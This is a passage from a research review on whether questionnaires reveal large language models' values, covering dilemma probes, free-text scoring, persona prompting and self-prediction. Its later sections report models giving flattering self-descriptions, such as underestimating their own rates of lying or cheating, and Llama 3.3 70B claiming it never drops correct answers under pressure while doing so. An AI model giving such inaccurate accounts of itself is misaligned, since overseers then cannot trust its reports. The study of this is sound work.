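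### Survey questions turned into dilemmas

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison for the cultural map, using 600 dilemmas based on the map's ten indicators. In one dilemma, the model chooses whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose, rather than rating how important religion is. Three small open models answered the survey questions and chose between two options in each dilemma.

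The dilemmas placed all three models further toward secular-rational and self-expression values than their direct answers did. Some direct answers contained little information. Llama refused to answer 10% of the questions with a short persona prompt and 30% with a detailed one, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. The dilemmas offered no middle option, so they could reveal leanings that the direct answers did not show. The difference could also have arisen because the dilemmas measured something else.

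A test on 65 Vietnamese respondents helps to separate these possibilities. Each person answered the ten survey questions and three dilemmas for each.

| Survey question | Correlation with choices in matching dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Qualities that children should learn | 0.41 |
| Happiness | 0.20 |
| Signing a petition | 0.13 |
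| National pride | 0.12 |
| Abortion | 0.07 |
| Most important goals for the country | −0.11 |
| Trust in other people | −0.30 |

The paper counts six of the ten questions as validated: the first four, trust, and abortion, which passed a different statistical test. But the correlation for trust has the wrong sign, because people who said that most people can be trusted chose the trusting option less often than others did. A model that gives a trusting answer to the survey and then chooses caution in the dilemmas is inconsistent in a similar way. The dilemmas are a better check on a model's answers about God, authority and homosexuality, where people's stated values and choices were correlated in the expected direction.

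### Values inferred from free text

Researchers can also skip the fixed options and infer values from whatever a model writes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo break a text into short statements, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, which they had trained for the task, estimated whether each statement supports or opposes a value. If $p_s$ and $p_o$ are the probabilities of support and opposition, a relevant statement's score is

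$$w = p_s - p_o$$

A statement with a 90% probability of supporting universalism and a 5% probability of opposing it scores 0.85. A model's score for universalism is the average over all the relevant statements in its output.

The team tested whether such scores predict how 17 models compare on a safety benchmark. Predictions from free-text scores were correct 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for an earlier test that adapts questionnaire items for models and 56.7% for the questionnaires themselves. If guessing would be correct half the time, the questionnaires were only 6.7 percentage points better than chance.

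But the comparison favored the free-text scores, which Ye and colleagues derived from the models' responses to 100 prompts from the same benchmark's data. If a model agrees to a dangerous request, that is direct evidence about its safety, whether or not the method correctly identifies its values. The questionnaire scores were based on answers about unrelated topics. A fairer test would infer values from ordinary conversations and then use them to predict responses to dangerous requests.

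Evidence that the method works for people is also limited. When the researchers applied it to 791 blogs, its scores for Schwartz's four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with the matching scores from an older word-counting method.

### Models that receive a value to act on

The most positive results come from models prompted with a value. Yehudai and colleagues prompted seven models with descriptions of values and gave them the PVQ and five other measures of behavior or personality. For each measure, they correlated the simulated people's value scores with their answers on that measure, then compared the pattern of correlations with the pattern in human studies. A similarity of 100 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

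| Measure | What the model answered | Average similarity | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep a sum of money or give it to a partner, with an equal sum going to charity | 77.7 | 59.4 to 87.9 |
| Everyday behavior | How often it did each of 85 things in the past year | 72.5 | 60.1 to 78.5 |
| Personality | 60 statements about the Big Five traits | 64.4 | 54.9 to 70.6 |
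| Donations | How likely it was to give to nine kinds of cause | 45.2 | 36.9 to 49.8 |
| Helping others | How often it helps, shares and comforts | 39.1 | −4.1 to 60.4 |

The models have information about how people with different values tend to behave, but the similarity scores do not measure how strongly those values predict behavior. If universalism, security and power had correlations with giving of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 in people and 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in a model, the similarity score would be a perfect 100, even though the model greatly exaggerated the relationship.

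All five measures are also questionnaires or hypothetical choices. No model gave away money or helped anyone, and a model can't have done anything "in the past year". The earlier donation test with GPT-3 had the same limitation. A prompt about power is close in meaning to a question about keeping money, so a model can infer the expected answer. Song's personas also succeeded on such questions, but not when measured by the probabilities the model gave to realistic responses.

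In one variation, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of a value with a PVQ that a model given that description had filled in earlier. The average similarity fell from 59.0 to 41.5. GPT-OSS-120B scored 67.6 with the completed questionnaire and 65.6 with the description, but three of the seven models scored below 20 with the questionnaire. The PVQ answers evidently contained enough information to predict the other answers, although some models couldn't use it. The experiment didn't test whether a model's own default scores predict its default behavior.

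### Recognizing the test and giving approved answers

Models may do well on questionnaires because the items make their purpose obvious. Song and colleagues showed seven models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measures that value. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct matches that a model finds with the share of its matches that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The average was about 0.7 for the two versions of the PVQ and 0.10 for the realistic responses. Even a simple program that compares the meanings of sentences assigned 78% of the PVQ-40 items to the right value.

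A model that recognizes items about benevolence can rate them all highly, which produces a consistent score. It may also rate them highly because training has taught it to present itself as kind. Song and colleagues consider both effects likely and note that the models' PVQ profiles favor benevolence and universalism over power.

That profile is weak evidence that models give socially approved answers, because people rank the values in much the same way. People can also recognize what an item measures. For example, anyone can see that a portrait of a man who wants to be rich is about wealth. The low F1 for realistic responses is partly due to how those responses were labeled, since a model cannot recognize a label that arose by chance.

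If models give approved answers, the mismatch should also run in a consistent direction. For example, if they hide an attraction to power, power should rank consistently lower on the questionnaire than in the response probabilities. Song and colleagues found no value that moved in the same direction in all eight models. Approved answering may still affect some models, but it can't fully explain the mismatch.

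Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured flattering answers more directly. Instead of values questionnaires, they used nine tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and cheating on tasks. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would behave in a certain way and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. For harmful behaviors, the models' estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user objected, whatever the subject, but it did abandon correct answers, at rates that varied by subject.

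### How much of the mismatch is peculiar to models

People's stated values can also be weakly related to their behavior, so a weak relationship does not by itself set models apart. *STONIC* points out that social psychologists have long known about the gap between people's attitudes and their actions. In the human data that Nunes and colleagues used, MFQ scores explained at most 38% of the variation in vignette ratings, and those ratings are judgments, which should be easier to predict than actions. Huang's 47 respondents did little better than the models, and the Vietnamese respondents' survey answers had no clear relationship with their choices on several topics.

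People's answers do, however, contain information about them as individuals. Someone who scores high on loyalty tends to condemn disloyalty more than other people. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' self-descriptions are similarly specific to the model giving them. Each of their tests measures behavior under many conditions, such as different school subjects or scenarios, so they could correlate a model's predicted rates with its actual ones.

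| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, weighing its stated values against each other | 0.09 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, with the same questions but about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
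| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general or other models' answers about themselves. The three newest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

Differences between models accounted for only about 4% of the predictable variation in which school subjects were hard for them, so a model had little to report about itself on those tests. On tests of whether models follow a company's rules while carrying out tasks, such differences accounted for up to 97%. Self-reports were poor on both kinds of test.

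Blandfort and Pawar did not use the MFQ or the PVQ, and they cite several studies in which models' stated preferences or values did predict behavior in specific settings. But most of the questionnaire studies lack their key comparison, which is whether a model's own answers predict its behavior better than another model's answers do. Nearly all current models score high on benevolence and give similar advice, so when one of them gives kind advice, another model's score might have predicted it just as well as its own.
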